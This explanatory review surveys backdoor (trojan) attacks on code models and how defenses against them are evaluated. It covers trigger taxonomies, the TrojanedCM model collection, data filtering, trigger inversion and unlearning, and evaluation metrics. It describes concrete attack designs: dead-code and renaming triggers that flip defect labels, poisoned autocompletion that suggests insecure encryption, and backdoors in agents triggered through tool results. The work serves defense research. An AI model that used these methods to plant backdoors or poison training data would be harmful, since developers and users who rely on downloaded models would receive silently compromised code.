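# Evaluating Backdoor Defenses for Code Models: Benchmarks, Metrics and Realistic Threats

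## What is a backdoored code model, and what can a defense do about it?

Code models are neural networks that read or write program source code. Programmers use them to complete half-written functions, find bugs, search a codebase or draft documentation. A backdoored code model is one that an attacker has tampered with so that it behaves normally on ordinary inputs but misbehaves when an input contains a hidden signal. Researchers also call a backdoor a trojan. Most people who use code models did not train them. They download the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or send requests to someone else's server, and ordinary testing does not reveal a backdoor to them.

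### A defect detector with a blind spot

Suppose a company wants a model that reads a C function and answers "defective" or "not defective". It trains the model on Devign, a public dataset of labeled functions from open-source projects, with 21,854 functions for training and 2,732 for the final test. An attacker who can alter part of the training data picks some defective functions, inserts a harmless statement into each, and changes its label to "not defective".

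*TrojanedCM* (Hussain, Rabin and Alipour, 2023), a public collection of clean and backdoored code models, gives an example of this kind. The function sets up an emulated processor and may lack checks against buffer overflows. The extra statement asserts that −15 is no greater than 0. This assertion is always true, so the program runs exactly as before and the defect is still there, but the label is now wrong.

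A model trained on this data learns what it can about real defects from the unaltered functions, and learns from the altered ones that the assertion always goes with the label "not defective". The assertion never appears in ordinary code, so the detector scores about as well on the standard test functions as one trained on clean data. But anyone who adds the assertion to a vulnerable function has a good chance of getting the detector to label it "not defective".

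The assertion is the trigger, the part or property of an input that activates the backdoor. The answer "not defective" is the attack target, the output that the attacker wants. *Trojans in Large Language Models of Code* (Hussain, Rabin and colleagues, 2024) lists "payload" as another name for the target, and notes that it can be the same for every triggered input, as here, or a small change to whatever the model would otherwise have produced. The trigger can also be a pattern that already occurs in some of the code, in which case the attacker only has to change the outputs that go with it.

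The poison rate is the share of training samples that the attacker has altered. In *TrojanedCM* it was between 2% and 5%, which on Devign would be between 440 and 1,090 functions.

Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning training data, but they can also edit a model's weights directly, or train a backdoored model and publish it. *Security of Language Models for Code* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 68 papers on attacks and defenses. Of the 16 on backdoor attacks, 13 used data poisoning and 4 used model poisoning, with one using both. The difference matters to a defender because a victim who receives a finished model may never see the poisoned samples.

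### The models and their tasks

Training a code model usually takes two steps. In pre-training, the model learns from a very large body of unlabeled code and text, typically by filling in blanked-out pieces. In fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on a much smaller set of examples for one task.

Pre-training takes far more computation than fine-tuning. Ahmad, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *Unified Pre-training for Program Understanding and Generation*, pre-trained their model PLBART on 680 million Java and Python functions and 47 million posts from a programmers' forum, which took eight graphics processors about eleven and a half days. They then fine-tuned it for each task on a single processor. Hussain, Rabin and Alipour introduced their poison during fine-tuning, the step that produced the defect detector above.

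Code models perform two kinds of tasks. In code-understanding tasks, the model outputs a label, a ranking or a description. For example, it might classify a function as defective or not, determine whether two functions do the same thing (clone detection), or find the snippet that best matches a search query. In code-generation tasks, the model outputs code, such as a Java method written from an English request or a repaired version of a buggy function.

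Summarization, where a model reads a function and writes a sentence about it, has features of both understanding and generation. Chen and colleagues' review classifies it as generation because the model produces its answer word by word. For testing defenses, it is more useful to separate tasks by whether their output is code, because somebody may run the code. Under that grouping, summarization belongs with understanding.

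Three small models are common in this research. CodeBERT (Feng, Guo and colleagues, 2020) has 125 million parameters (individual weights) and turns code into vectors that a classifier or search engine can use. PLBART has about 140 million and can both classify and write. CodeT5 (Wang and colleagues, 2021) also does both, and *TrojanedCM* includes versions with 60, 220 and 770 million parameters. In the 2024 review's table of models, which covers backdoors and other attacks, 24 studies used CodeBERT, 12 used CodeT5, 4 used PLBART and 1 used GPT-4.

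These are tiny models by current standards. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025 and that many people use for coding, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 8,000 times as many as CodeBERT, although it uses only about 32 billion of them at each step. Even models described as "large" in this literature can be much smaller than that. In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) list StarCoder and DeepSeek-Coder as large-scale models, and the versions they tested have 1 billion and 1.3 billion parameters.

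### Where a defense can act

A defender can step in before training, during it or afterwards. What is possible at each point depends mostly on what the defender holds.

Before training, the defender can filter the data by finding and removing the poisoned samples, then train on the rest. Papers call this a "pre-training defense", although the data is often fine-tuning data. The defender needs access to the training set. Two standard methods also require a first model trained on the suspect data, because they look for poison in the model's internal representations, the vectors it computes for each sample before producing its output.

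- **Spectral signatures.** The defender computes the directions along which these vectors vary most and scores each sample by how far out it lies. Poisoned samples tend to score high because the trigger leaves a common trace in their vectors, so the defender deletes the top of the list.
- **Activation clustering.** The defender sorts the vectors into two groups with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest group center. If one group is suspiciously small, the defender treats it as the poison and removes it.

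Both methods were first developed for other areas of machine learning and did not transfer perfectly to code. According to the 2024 review, the researchers who adapted spectral signatures found that a single direction did not always separate clean samples from poisoned ones, so they used several.

KillBadCode, a newer filter from *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* (2025), uses a simple statistical model of which tokens (words and symbols) usually follow which, instead of a neural network. It looks for tokens whose removal makes the surrounding code more predictable, and discards the samples that contain them. It should catch something like an assertion about −15 in the middle of processor code, but a trigger that looks like normal code should be harder to detect.

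During training, the defender changes how the model learns without changing the data. This requires control of the training run as well as the data, but the defender doesn't have to identify the bad samples. The example in the 2024 review is DeCE (Deceptive Cross-Entropy). Cross-entropy is the usual loss, the penalty that training tries to minimize. It grows without limit as the probability the model assigns to the given label approaches zero, so a few mislabeled samples can have a very large effect on the weights.

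DeCE gradually blends the model's predictions with a second, "deceptive" distribution before computing the penalty. It also softens the labels, so the model is less likely to become certain of any of them. The method assumes that models learn ordinary patterns before triggers, so limiting late overfitting should hurt the backdoor more than the real task.

After training, a defender has three options: scan the model for a backdoor, remove the backdoor, or leave the model unchanged and screen its inputs. Scanning and removal usually need the model's weights and a small set of clean samples.

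- **Trigger inversion.** For each possible output, the defender searches for a short string of tokens that pushes clean samples toward that output when inserted into them. If one output is far easier to reach than the others, the defender suspects a backdoor and takes the string as an approximation of its trigger.
- **Unlearning.** The defender puts the recovered trigger into clean samples, keeps their correct labels, and trains the model a little further on them. This breaks the link between trigger and target, while ordinary samples in the same training help to preserve everything else.

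In symbols, *Securing Code Understanding* writes the quantity that inversion tries to make small as

$$\mathcal{L}_{inv}(t, y) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D'}\left[\mathcal{L}(f(x \oplus t),\, y)\right]$$

Here *t* is the candidate trigger, *y* is the suspected target output, *D′* is the small clean set, *f* is the model, and *x ⊕ t* is a clean sample with the candidate trigger inserted. The loss 𝓛 is low when the model outputs *y*. For the defect detector, the defender runs the search twice, once for each label.

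*Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding* (2024) introduces EliBadCode, which combines inversion with unlearning and shortens the search by trying only tokens that could form legal names in the programming language. A model that writes code has no short list of possible outputs to go through, so the defender has to guess what the attacker might want. If inversion returns the wrong string, unlearning may well leave the real backdoor in place.

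Screening has the fewest requirements. OSEQL, another method in the 2024 review, deletes one line of the input at a time and checks how the model's prediction changes. In the running example, removing the assertion should sharply lower the detector's confidence in "not defective", while removing most other lines should change it little. A person then inspects the line whose removal has an unusually large effect.

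This requires only query access, the ability to send inputs and read the answers, as long as the answers include some measure of confidence. It takes one extra query per line of code. *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding* points out that methods of this kind cannot determine whether a model has a backdoor until they receive a triggered input.

### Who holds what

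Which of these methods a defender can use depends on their access to the model and its training data. A company that collects its own data and trains its own model can try all of them, while one that only rents access to a model can do little more than screen inputs. Hussain, Rabin and Alipour observe that most large language models come without their training data, and that it is hard to write a test for a backdoor without knowing what kind to expect. Users of such a model can still examine its weights if those are public.

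A common case lies between these. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), a paper on removing backdoors from large text-generating models, describes a defender who fine-tunes a pre-trained model received from someone else. This defender can inspect every fine-tuning sample but knows nothing about the pre-training data. The paper also assumes that the defender knows what kind of behavior the attacker wants, such as getting the model to ignore its safety rules. That is a strong assumption about an unknown attacker, and it is worth checking for assumptions like it before comparing defenses.

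*SoK* (2025), a "systematization of knowledge" survey of backdoor defenses across machine learning, found that nearly 60% of the defenses act after training. It argues that this neglects the earlier stages, where a defense can be more effective, but acknowledges that filtering training data is impractical for people who download a model somebody else trained.

There are too few papers on backdoor defenses for code models to show a trend. The 2024 review, whose search ran to August of that year, found only four that propose a defense. Two of these defenses filter data, one changes training and one screens inputs.

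### What a test has to establish

An evaluation of a defense has to show that the backdoor no longer works and that the model is still useful. Either is trivial to achieve alone. A defense could stop every trigger by making a defect detector label all functions defective, or preserve all of the detector's accuracy by leaving it unchanged. A usable result therefore includes at least how often triggered inputs still produce the attack target and how well the model performs on ordinary inputs.

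Chen and colleagues' results in *Securing Code Understanding* show why accuracy deserves as much attention as the attack's success rate. They tested defenses against triggers that inversion had found in unpoisoned models, but the two measurements are the same as for a planted backdoor. With CodeBERT as a defect detector, the triggers flipped the prediction for 37.7% of functions before unlearning and 1.9% after. Accuracy rose from 61.3% to 62.6%, although a detector that is wrong almost four times in ten was of modest use to begin with.

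In code search, the same treatment weakened the attack but also made the models worse at finding the right snippet. Snippets containing a trigger moved from an average of 27% of the way down the results to 49%. But CodeBERT's score for placing the right snippet near the top fell from 81.6 to 79.1, and that of UniXcoder, a similar model, fell from 82.6 to 78.0.

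## How are triggers in code classified, and which kinds do the tests leave out?

A defense that stops one kind of trigger may miss another, so a test result means little unless the reader knows which triggers were tested. The always-true assertion that fooled the defect detector is only one kind. In their 2024 review, Hussain and colleagues describe triggers by six properties, which they call aspects. The aspects are separate, so a full description of a trigger covers all six.

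### The six aspects

Pipeline stage is the point in training at which the attacker introduces the trigger. The assertion about −15 was a fine-tuning trigger. *Multi-target Backdoor Attacks for Code Pre-trained Models* (2023) uses pre-training triggers, such as an `if` statement whose condition, `sin(0.7) < -1`, is never true. One poisoned pre-trained model can carry its backdoor into several tasks, and a defender who inspects the fine-tuning data will find nothing wrong.

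The number of input features matters because the input to a code model often has several parts, such as code and English comments. Hussain and colleagues adapt their examples from Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020), in *You Autocomplete Me*, who poisoned models that complete Python code as a programmer types. One attack target was `ECB`, an insecure encryption mode that reveals which blocks of the data are identical. The trigger is single-feature if `AES.MODE_` is enough to set off the backdoor, and multi-feature if the model also needs the comment:

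```python
# Encrypt the key
encryptor = AES.new(key, AES.MODE_
```

A targeted trigger goes only into samples that have a certain property, while an untargeted one goes into samples picked at random. In the review's example, the insecure suggestion appears only in files that begin with `# Copyright 2019, 2020 HStopPC`, where HStopPC is a made-up company. The company name in effect becomes part of the trigger, so this trigger is also multi-feature.

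Such an attack can target a single repository. When Schuster and colleagues did this with a completion model based on GPT-2, the chance that ECB was the top suggestion in that repository rose from 0% to 73%, while the model almost never put it first in other repositories. The untargeted version raised the chance from 0% to 100% everywhere. A tester who tried the targeted model only on files from other repositories would probably have missed the attack.

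(The word "targeted" has another meaning in this literature. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020), in *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*, use it for any backdoor whose output the attacker has chosen.)

Content variability has the most categories. A fixed trigger is the same in every poisoned sample, for example `assert(10 > 5)`. A dynamic trigger changes from sample to sample, in one of four ways:

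- Grammar-based triggers are pieces of dead code (code that never runs or has no effect) that a program generates at random from a few rules. One sample might receive `if random() < -57: print('s3')` and another `while random() < -12: print('s1')`. Since `random()` returns a number between 0 and 1, neither `print` ever runs.
- Distribution-centric triggers blend in with the rest of the data, usually because another model helped to create them. An example is a plausible but useless loop such as `int max=0; for(int i=0;i<10;i++){max=max+i;}`. AFRAIDOOR, the attack in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023), instead renames variables differently in each function.
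- Partial triggers are fragments of a longer trigger. If the whole trigger is `if 5 > 15: print('printer'); print('comp')`, some of the poisoned samples might contain only `if 5 > 15: print('comp')`.
- Parametric triggers contain a slot whose content the model learns to copy into its output. The slot holds a different random word in each poisoned sample, and the same word turns up in that sample's output. If the slot later holds `render`, the model writes `render`.

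Hussain and colleagues introduced the last two categories themselves. For partial triggers, let $D_T$ be a training set in which some samples contain the trigger *T*, and let $D_{T'}$ be the same set after the attacker has cut *T* down to a fragment *T′* in some of those samples. Then *T′* is a partial trigger of *T* if

$$\left|\mathrm{ASR}(D_T) - \mathrm{ASR}(D_{T'})\right| \le \varepsilon$$

where each term is the attack success rate of a model trained on that set, measured on inputs that contain the whole of *T*, and ε is a small threshold that they leave open. This means that nobody can tell a partial trigger by looking at it. It takes two training runs to find out whether a fragment qualifies. The idea comes from an earlier finding that deleting random statements from programs hardly changed how well some code models performed.

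*TrojanPuzzle* (2023) uses parametric triggers. The suspicious part of the attack target never has to appear in the poisoned data, so a filter that searches the data for it will find nothing.

The code context aspect applies only to triggers in code. Hussain and colleagues call a trigger structural if it changes the code's semantics, for example by adding statements, and semantic if it preserves them, for example by renaming `getConnection` to `ret_Val_`.

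Finally, a trigger's size is the number of tokens it contains. `AES.MODE_` is a multi-token trigger because it splits into `AES` and `MODE_`, while one word added to a search query can be a single token. Models split text differently, so a long variable name might be one token for one model and four for another.

The same group had published nearly the same six aspects a year earlier in *A Survey of Trojans in Neural Models of Source Code* (Hussain, Rabin and colleagues, 2023). That survey covered 11 papers about how models interpret their inputs and 10 about trojans, including some on images and ordinary text. The 2024 review drops the papers on interpretation and compares ten attack papers that are all about code. The 2023 survey leaves out soft-prompting triggers, which influence a model only while it is in use, because they don't change the weights.

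### What ten attack papers used

Hussain and colleagues chose the ten papers based on date (2021 or later), venue and how distinct their attacks were. The counts below come from their comparison chart. A paper counts more than once if it used several kinds of trigger.

| Aspect | Number of papers, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Pipeline stage | fine-tuning 9, pre-training 2 |
| Input features | single 8, multiple 2 |
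| Samples | untargeted 7, targeted 5 |
| Content | fixed 9, grammar-based 5, distribution-centric 3, parametric 1, partial 0 |
| Code context | semantic 5, structural 4, not applicable 3 |
| Size | multi-token 9, single-token 3 |

Fine-tuning is the most common choice because it takes far fewer resources and pre-trained models are easy to get. Nine papers used fixed triggers, though several used them only as baselines for something more elaborate. Nobody had tried a partial trigger, and the only two multi-feature attacks were Schuster and colleagues' and one on code search.

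People who test defenses mostly borrow their triggers from attack papers like these. *CodePurify* (2024) tests its defense for code models against four attacks, three that insert dead code and one that renames identifiers. It leaves out two other triggers from the same sources. One is constant unfolding, which replaces a number with a longer expression of equal value and so needs code that contains a number. The other is a statement written by a language model, which someone has to select by hand. These are understandable reasons for a researcher to leave the triggers out, but they wouldn't necessarily deter an attacker.

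*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) tested 252 combinations of attack and defense settings, which took 1,260 hours of GPU computation. But the combinations included only three trigger designs: fixed, grammar-based and adaptive (the paper's word for triggers that depend on the surrounding code).

The selection of triggers has not changed much since. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (2026) uses five families of trigger. Three are dead code, and the other two are renaming and constant unfolding, which might rewrite `67` as `67 + (1+2-3)*33`.

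How well a defense appears to work can depend on the trigger. Hussain and colleagues report that about 85% of AFRAIDOOR's triggers got past spectral signatures, a filter that looks for outliers among the model's internal vectors. Varying the trigger does not always make a backdoor harder to plant. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi expected grammar-based triggers, which vary, to work less well than fixed ones, but found them almost as effective.

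### Is dead code "structural" or "semantic"?

A program's semantics usually means what the program does when it runs. Dead code does not change that, so under the review's own definitions for the code context aspect, it should be a semantic trigger. Hussain and colleagues instead class it as structural and say that it changes the semantics.

Most of the literature disagrees with them and treats dead code as preserving a program's semantics. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi proposed dead code as a trigger because it doesn't change the program's behavior. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* says that functions containing dead code keep their semantics, and Le and colleagues write that all three of their trigger designs preserve functionality. In *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) classify both dead code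 and renaming as triggers that preserve semantics.

Hussain and colleagues credit the distinction to Rabin, Bui and colleagues (2020), who tested in *On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models* whether models give the same answer after a rewrite that preserves a program's behavior. But Rabin and colleagues include adding an unused statement among their six semantics-preserving changes. They describe structure separately, using the program's syntax tree, the nested outline of its statements and expressions. Renaming a variable keeps the tree's shape, adding an unused statement adds a few nodes, and turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop changes the tree extensively.

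Triggers differ in whether they change what the program does and whether they change the shape of its syntax tree. Renaming does neither, dead code changes only the tree, and a new statement that runs, such as `c = c % 10`, can change both. The 2024 taxonomy uses one pair of labels for both distinctions. Perhaps "structural" was meant to describe the tree, in which case the name is reasonable and only the definition is wrong.

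The labels are not consistent within the group's own work either. The 2024 chart lists *Multi-target Backdoor Attacks for Code Pre-trained Models* under "semantic", although its code triggers are dead code much like Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi's, which the chart lists under "structural". The 2023 survey reports that semantic triggers were more common, by four papers to three, and explains that they are stealthier because they leave the program's semantics unchanged. That explanation applies just as well to dead code, since the same survey says that grammar-generated dead code does not change a program's behavior.

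The word "semantic" has other meanings outside this group. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defends models that write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Its "semantic" trigger is a natural-sounding adjective in an English request, such as "security" in "provide security Verilog module". *Lethe* (2025), a defense for general language models, describes attacks in which the topic or meaning of the text is the trigger. It calls these attacks "triggerless" because there is no particular word to look for.

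The definition of "semantic" matters when a defense claims to cover semantic triggers. Suppose a defense replaces every identifier with a standard name, such as `var1` or `var2`. It should remove triggers that consist of unusual names, so its developers could report success on semantic triggers as Hussain and colleagues define them. But every dead-code trigger would remain, so the claim would be false under the definition most other papers use.

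Ye and colleagues regard dead code as fairly easy to remove by static analysis, which examines a program without running it, but this seems optimistic for the harder examples. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi found that the Clang compiler, at its highest optimization level, could not determine that `sin(x) < -2` is always false, and a Java verification tool also failed to prove it.

Yang and colleagues can make a strong claim about "semantic" triggers as they define the term. Their defense extracts the functional requirements from the request, such as "8-bit synchronous counter", and steers the model toward them. In models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the trigger word "security" succeeded at most 1.3% of the time, because the extraction step reliably drops it. This result does not apply to renamed variables or dead code. They also acknowledge that a trigger disguised as a functional requirement,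 such as a special case for one input value, might survive the extraction.

### What the six aspects leave out

The largest omission is the attack target. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi define a backdoor as a pair of operations: *t*, which puts the trigger into an input *x*, and *r*, which turns the correct output *y* into the one that the attacker wants. The backdoor's success rate is then

$$\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[F(t(x)) = r(y)\right]$$

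where *F* is the model and 𝒟 the distribution of ordinary samples. The six aspects describe *t* in detail and say nothing about *r*.

Hussain and colleagues distinguish static targets, like the label "not defective", from dynamic ones, which modify the normal output, but they don't make this distinction an aspect. A backdoored summarizer with a dynamic target might put "This method is thread safe" in front of an otherwise correct description. A defender who relies on trigger inversion would have to guess that sentence.

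None of the review's aspects records who supplies the trigger either, although its definition of a trigger allows for text that was already in the code. To exploit the defect detector, the attacker has to get the assertion into the code it reads. By contrast, Schuster and colleagues' attacker never touches the input. A programmer who needs encryption activates the backdoor by typing `AES.MODE_` in the normal course of work. The researchers' other attacks also targeted routine choices, promoting the outdated SSLv3 protocol for secure connections and too few iterations when deriving an encryption key from a password. A defense that removes suspicious insertions has nothing to remove in these cases.

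The tests also leave out triggers that change coding style. Ye and colleagues replace common constructions with rarer equivalents, such as `i++` with `i+=1`. Such a trigger adds no statements and doesn't have to change any names. It would count as semantic under the 2024 definitions, as renaming does, but a defense that standardizes names would not affect it.

The taxonomy also barely covers triggers outside the code. It records how many parts of the input a trigger spans but not which parts, and its code context aspect did not apply to three of the ten papers because their triggers were in English text. Coding assistants take instructions in English, and many now work as agents, which carry out a task in several steps and use tools.

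*Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents* (Yang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes triggers in the user's request from triggers in what the agent's tools return. One of the paper's shopping agents reacts when the user asks for sneakers, and another reacts when Adidas products appear in its search results. For a coding agent, the equivalent of those search results might be a file it opens or an error message. The paper also describes an attack in which the agent uses a tool of the attacker's choice but still gives the right final answer, so no output check would catch it.

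*BackdoorAgent* (2026) sorts attacks on agents by where the trigger enters: planning, memory or tools. In its tests with a GPT-based agent, triggers persisted in 44% of planning attacks, 78% of memory attacks and 60% of tool attacks, differences that a single "input" category would hide.

Finally, the taxonomy covers only triggers that an attacker planted. Models can also react to patterns that nobody planted, known as natural backdoors, and a test suite needs some way to distinguish these from planted backdoors.

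### Using the taxonomy as a checklist

With a few changes, the six aspects make a useful checklist for a test suite. For each trigger in the suite, the tester would write down:

- when it entered the model: in pre-training, in fine-tuning or through a direct edit of the weights;
- which parts of the input it occupies (code, comments, the user's request, tool results), and whether it needs several of them at once;
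- whether it went into all kinds of samples or only those with a certain property;
- whether an attacker has to add it at the time of use or an ordinary user would type it anyway;
- how its content varies, if at all;
- whether it adds statements, changes names or rewrites existing code, and separately whether the program still does the same thing;
- how many tokens it has, and whether they are all in one place;
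- what the attack target is, and whether it is the same for every input.

Because definitions of "structural" and "semantic" vary, the sixth item replaces both terms with descriptions that don't depend on a particular definition. Running the same triggered inputs through a clean model would help with natural backdoors.

Part of this checklist, applied to three of the defense tests above, gives the following picture.

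| Kind of trigger | *CodePurify* | Le and colleagues | Yang and colleagues (Verilog) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dead code | yes | yes | no |
| Grammar-based dead code | yes | yes | no |
| Renamed identifiers | yes | yes | no |
| Adapted to the surrounding code | no | yes | no |
| Rewritten coding style | no | no | no |
| Words or sentences in the request | no | no | yes |
| Tool results | no | no | no |

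The Verilog test shares no kind of trigger with the other two tests. Even if its paper and *CodePurify* both report a low attack success rate, the results are about different problems.

No test suite can cover every kind of trigger. The original six aspects alone allow 160 combinations (two options for each of five aspects, and five kinds of content), although some are impossible because a single token can't span two parts of the input. Choosing triggers that lack whatever the defense relies on is more practical. A filter that searches for out-of-place tokens should be tested on triggers made of ordinary ones. OSEQL, which deletes one line at a time and checks how the prediction changes, should be tested on a renamed variable that occurs on many lines, because deleting any one line leaves the others in place.

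## What do TrojanedCM and other collections of trojaned models contain, and what can they test?

Testing a defense on a well-chosen trigger requires a model trained to react to that trigger. Hussain and colleagues published TrojanedCM, the source of the defect detector with the blind spot, in November 2023 so that other researchers wouldn't have to train such models themselves. Training its models had taken more than a couple of hundred hours on GPUs.

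TrojanedCM and similar collections were designed mainly for defenses that inspect a finished model's weights without running the model or seeing its training data. Such a defense would suit anyone who downloads a model from a stranger, but developing one takes many example models.

### Why weight inspection needs many models

Poisoned training samples affect a trained model only by changing its weights, and nobody knows in advance what those changes look like. So defenders collect models known to be clean and models known to be poisoned, and look for a consistent difference between the two groups.

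TrojAI, a research program that began in 2020 at IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, relied heavily on this idea. IARPA also paid for part of the work on TrojanedCM. TrojAI's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), describes a typical procedure. The defender reduces each model to a list of numbers, such as the minimum, maximum and mean of the weights in every layer. The defender then trains a standard classifier to separate clean models from poisoned ones, using each model's list as a single training sample.

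With so few samples, chance alone produces convincing differences between clean and poisoned models. If a backdoor left no trace in three fine-tuned copies of CodeBERT, one clean and two poisoned, the clean copy would still have a two-in-three chance of holding the highest or lowest value for any given weight, which would separate it perfectly from the other two. CodeBERT has 125 million weights, so about 83 million of them would wrongly appear to indicate a backdoor. The expected number falls to about 1,350 with ten clean and ten poisoned copies, and to practically zero with twenty of each.

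### What TrojanedCM contains

TrojanedCM contains 72 models, 27 clean and 45 poisoned. Hussain and colleagues started from nine pre-trained models: CodeBERT, PLBART, three sizes of CodeT5, and four versions of its successor CodeT5+. The CodeT5+ versions have 220 or 770 million parameters, and each size comes with and without extra training on Python.

Each of the nine models was fine-tuned for three tasks: defect detection on Devign, clone detection on 100,000 training pairs from the Java dataset BigCloneBench, and text-to-code on 100,000 samples from CONCODE, in which the model writes Java from an English description.

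There are three attacks. In the dead-code attack, a script picks a random statement in a defective function and inserts a line after it. The line comes from a prepared set of unused variable declarations, assertions that always hold and similar statements. In the renaming attack, the script renames one of the function's variables, using a prepared list of names, so `cpu` might become `panel_id`. Both of these attacks change the function's label to "not defective".

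The dead-code attack also works on clone detection, where it turns "clones" into "not clones". Hussain and colleagues first put the extra line at a random place in either of the two snippets. They got higher attack success rates by always putting it in the first quarter of the second snippet, and all the poisoned clone detectors in the collection use this version.

The third attack, for text-to-code, adds the word `exit` to the English request and the statement `System.exit(0);` to the code. This statement shuts down the running Java program. One version puts both additions at the beginning, and the other puts them in random places.

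TrojanedCM tried a harder attack on the two classification tasks but dropped it. The attack put triggers into samples of both classes and reversed each label, so that the trigger meant "give the opposite answer". The paper reports drastically lower success rates but gives no numbers. One likely reason is that a model must be able to predict the correct label before it can reverse it, and the defect detectors are often wrong. This wouldn't explain a failure on clone detection, where the models are right about 97% of the time. The missing models would have been a useful test of trigger inversion, which tries one output at a time and so might well overlook a trigger that pushes samples both ways.

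### Reading the results table

Each row below covers nine poisoned models, one per base model. The last two columns give accuracy for the classifiers and BLEU for text-to-code. BLEU measures how many short sequences of tokens the output shares with a reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task and attack | Attack success rate | Performance, poisoned models | Performance, clean models |
|---|---|---|---|
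| Defect detection, renaming | 93.3–99.3% | 60.4–63.1% | 60.8–64.0% |
| Defect detection, dead code | 42.9–87.0% | 60.3–63.9% | 60.8–64.0% |
| Clone detection, dead code | 97.2–100% | 97.0–98.2% | 96.8–97.5% |
| Text-to-code, fixed position | 97.6–100% | 23.1–29.0 | 23.2–30.0 |
| Text-to-code, random position | 75.1–98.1% | 22.8–28.8 | 23.2–30.0 |

Performance on clean inputs does not reveal the backdoors in any of these tasks. Of the 18 poisoned defect detectors, 7 are more accurate than their clean counterparts. On a test set of this size, chance can shift accuracy by almost two points in either direction, and most of the gaps between poisoned and clean models are smaller than that.

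The dead-code attack on defect detection is the only attack that often fails, and its success rate doesn't vary consistently with model size. In the CodeT5 family, the rate rises from 64.2% at 60 million parameters to 84.7% at 220 million and 86.8% at 770 million. In the CodeT5+ family, it falls from 87.0% at 220 million to 43.6% at 770 million. Testing only one family could therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about whether larger models are easier to backdoor.

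The Python versions of CodeT5+ have almost the same figures (85.9% and 42.9%), so the drop is probably not an accident of one training run. Something in the pre-training or fine-tuning of the larger CodeT5+ models seems a better explanation, but the authors don't report their fine-tuning settings.

The trigger's position seems to matter too. In text-to-code, a fixed position worked better than a random one for all nine base models. Some dead-code triggers may never reach the model, because models like CodeBERT read only a limited number of tokens and a line inserted late in a long function can fall past the cutoff. Variable renaming might have done better partly because a variable usually appears several times in a function.

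The 43% is also hard to interpret without a clean-model baseline, since a weak detector misses many defects with no trigger present.

### Defect detectors that barely detect defects

An accuracy of 60% to 64% is poor for a task with two possible answers, since always giving the more common one would score at least 50%, and more if the test set is unbalanced. Hussain and colleagues don't report the test set's class split, but a later experiment gives a rough baseline. In *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code*, Hussain, Rabin and Alipour (2024) froze the pre-trained weights of four of the nine base models and trained only the final classifier on clean data. These models scored between 54% and 57%. Training all the weights added only about 7 or 8 points.

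Such weak models make it easy for a bad defense to look good. TrojAI's main score for removing backdoors, called fidelity, multiplies the share of the attack that the defense eliminated by the share of the accuracy that it preserved:

$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\mathrm{Accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\mathrm{Accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

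If half of the test functions are defective, a useless defense that labels every function defective would stop every attack and lower accuracy from 62% to 50%. Its fidelity would be 1 × 50/62, or about 0.81. The best entry that Reese and colleagues show for TrojAI's round on removing backdoors from language models scored 0.52, though that round replaced accuracy with a score on MMLU, a general knowledge test. On Devign, counting only the accuracy above the guessing level would be fairer.

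Low accuracy also makes backdoor detection less reliable. Reese and colleagues call it a significant confounder, because a model that keeps misclassifying one category can look much like a backdoored one. False positives were a major problem throughout TrojAI, and many came from models making ordinary mistakes. The program therefore tried to make its models as accurate as possible. TrojanedCM's clone detectors are much more accurate than its defect detectors, so they are better for measuring how much a defense reduces a model's accuracy.

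### What the collection can't test

The 27 clean models include only one for each combination of base and task. For defect detection with CodeBERT, a researcher gets only the one clean and two poisoned copies from the example above. Comparing across bases doesn't help much, since their weights differ for many reasons unrelated to backdoors.

The 27 clean models are also too few to measure false alarms well. A detector that classified all 27 as clean could still have a false positive rate of about 10%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%, an evaluation would need about 59 clean models and no false alarms.

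The text-to-code target is a toy example, and Hussain and colleagues describe the attack as a proof of concept. A user would soon notice a program quitting at a stray `System.exit(0);`, and a defender could find the statement with a text search. A security hole in working code is much harder to notice. CodeScan, a later scanner for models that write code, was tested on 117 models its developers built for the purpose.

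TrojanedCM inserts all of its backdoors during fine-tuning. The nine base models are public, so a defender can subtract their weights from those of the trojaned models and examine only what changed. This would not reveal a backdoor that was already in the base model.

The biggest limitation today is that the fine-tuned models are unavailable. Hussain and colleagues explain on the project page that the models were on an internal university server and can't be offered because of storage constraints. The scripts for rebuilding them are still available. At four bytes per weight, all 72 models would take up roughly 100 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Hussain and colleagues also planned to add more models and datasets, but as of April 2026 the page lists the same three tasks and nine base models.

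Anyone who wants to use TrojanedCM now has to retrain the models. The new models should behave much like the original 72, but their weights are unlikely to be identical, so results about the original weights are hard to check.

### The search for trojan signatures

Hussain, Rabin and Alipour used the collection as intended in a 2024 study. Three years earlier, Greg Fields and colleagues had found what they called trojan signatures in the weights of image classifiers. A classifier's last layer has one row of weights for each class, and the model combines each row with the input's features to compute a score for that class. A trigger has to move many kinds of inputs into the target class, so the target's row must respond to a much wider range of features than the other rows, which gives it unusually large positive weights. On a plot of how often each weight value occurs, the target's curve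 is visibly to the right of the others.

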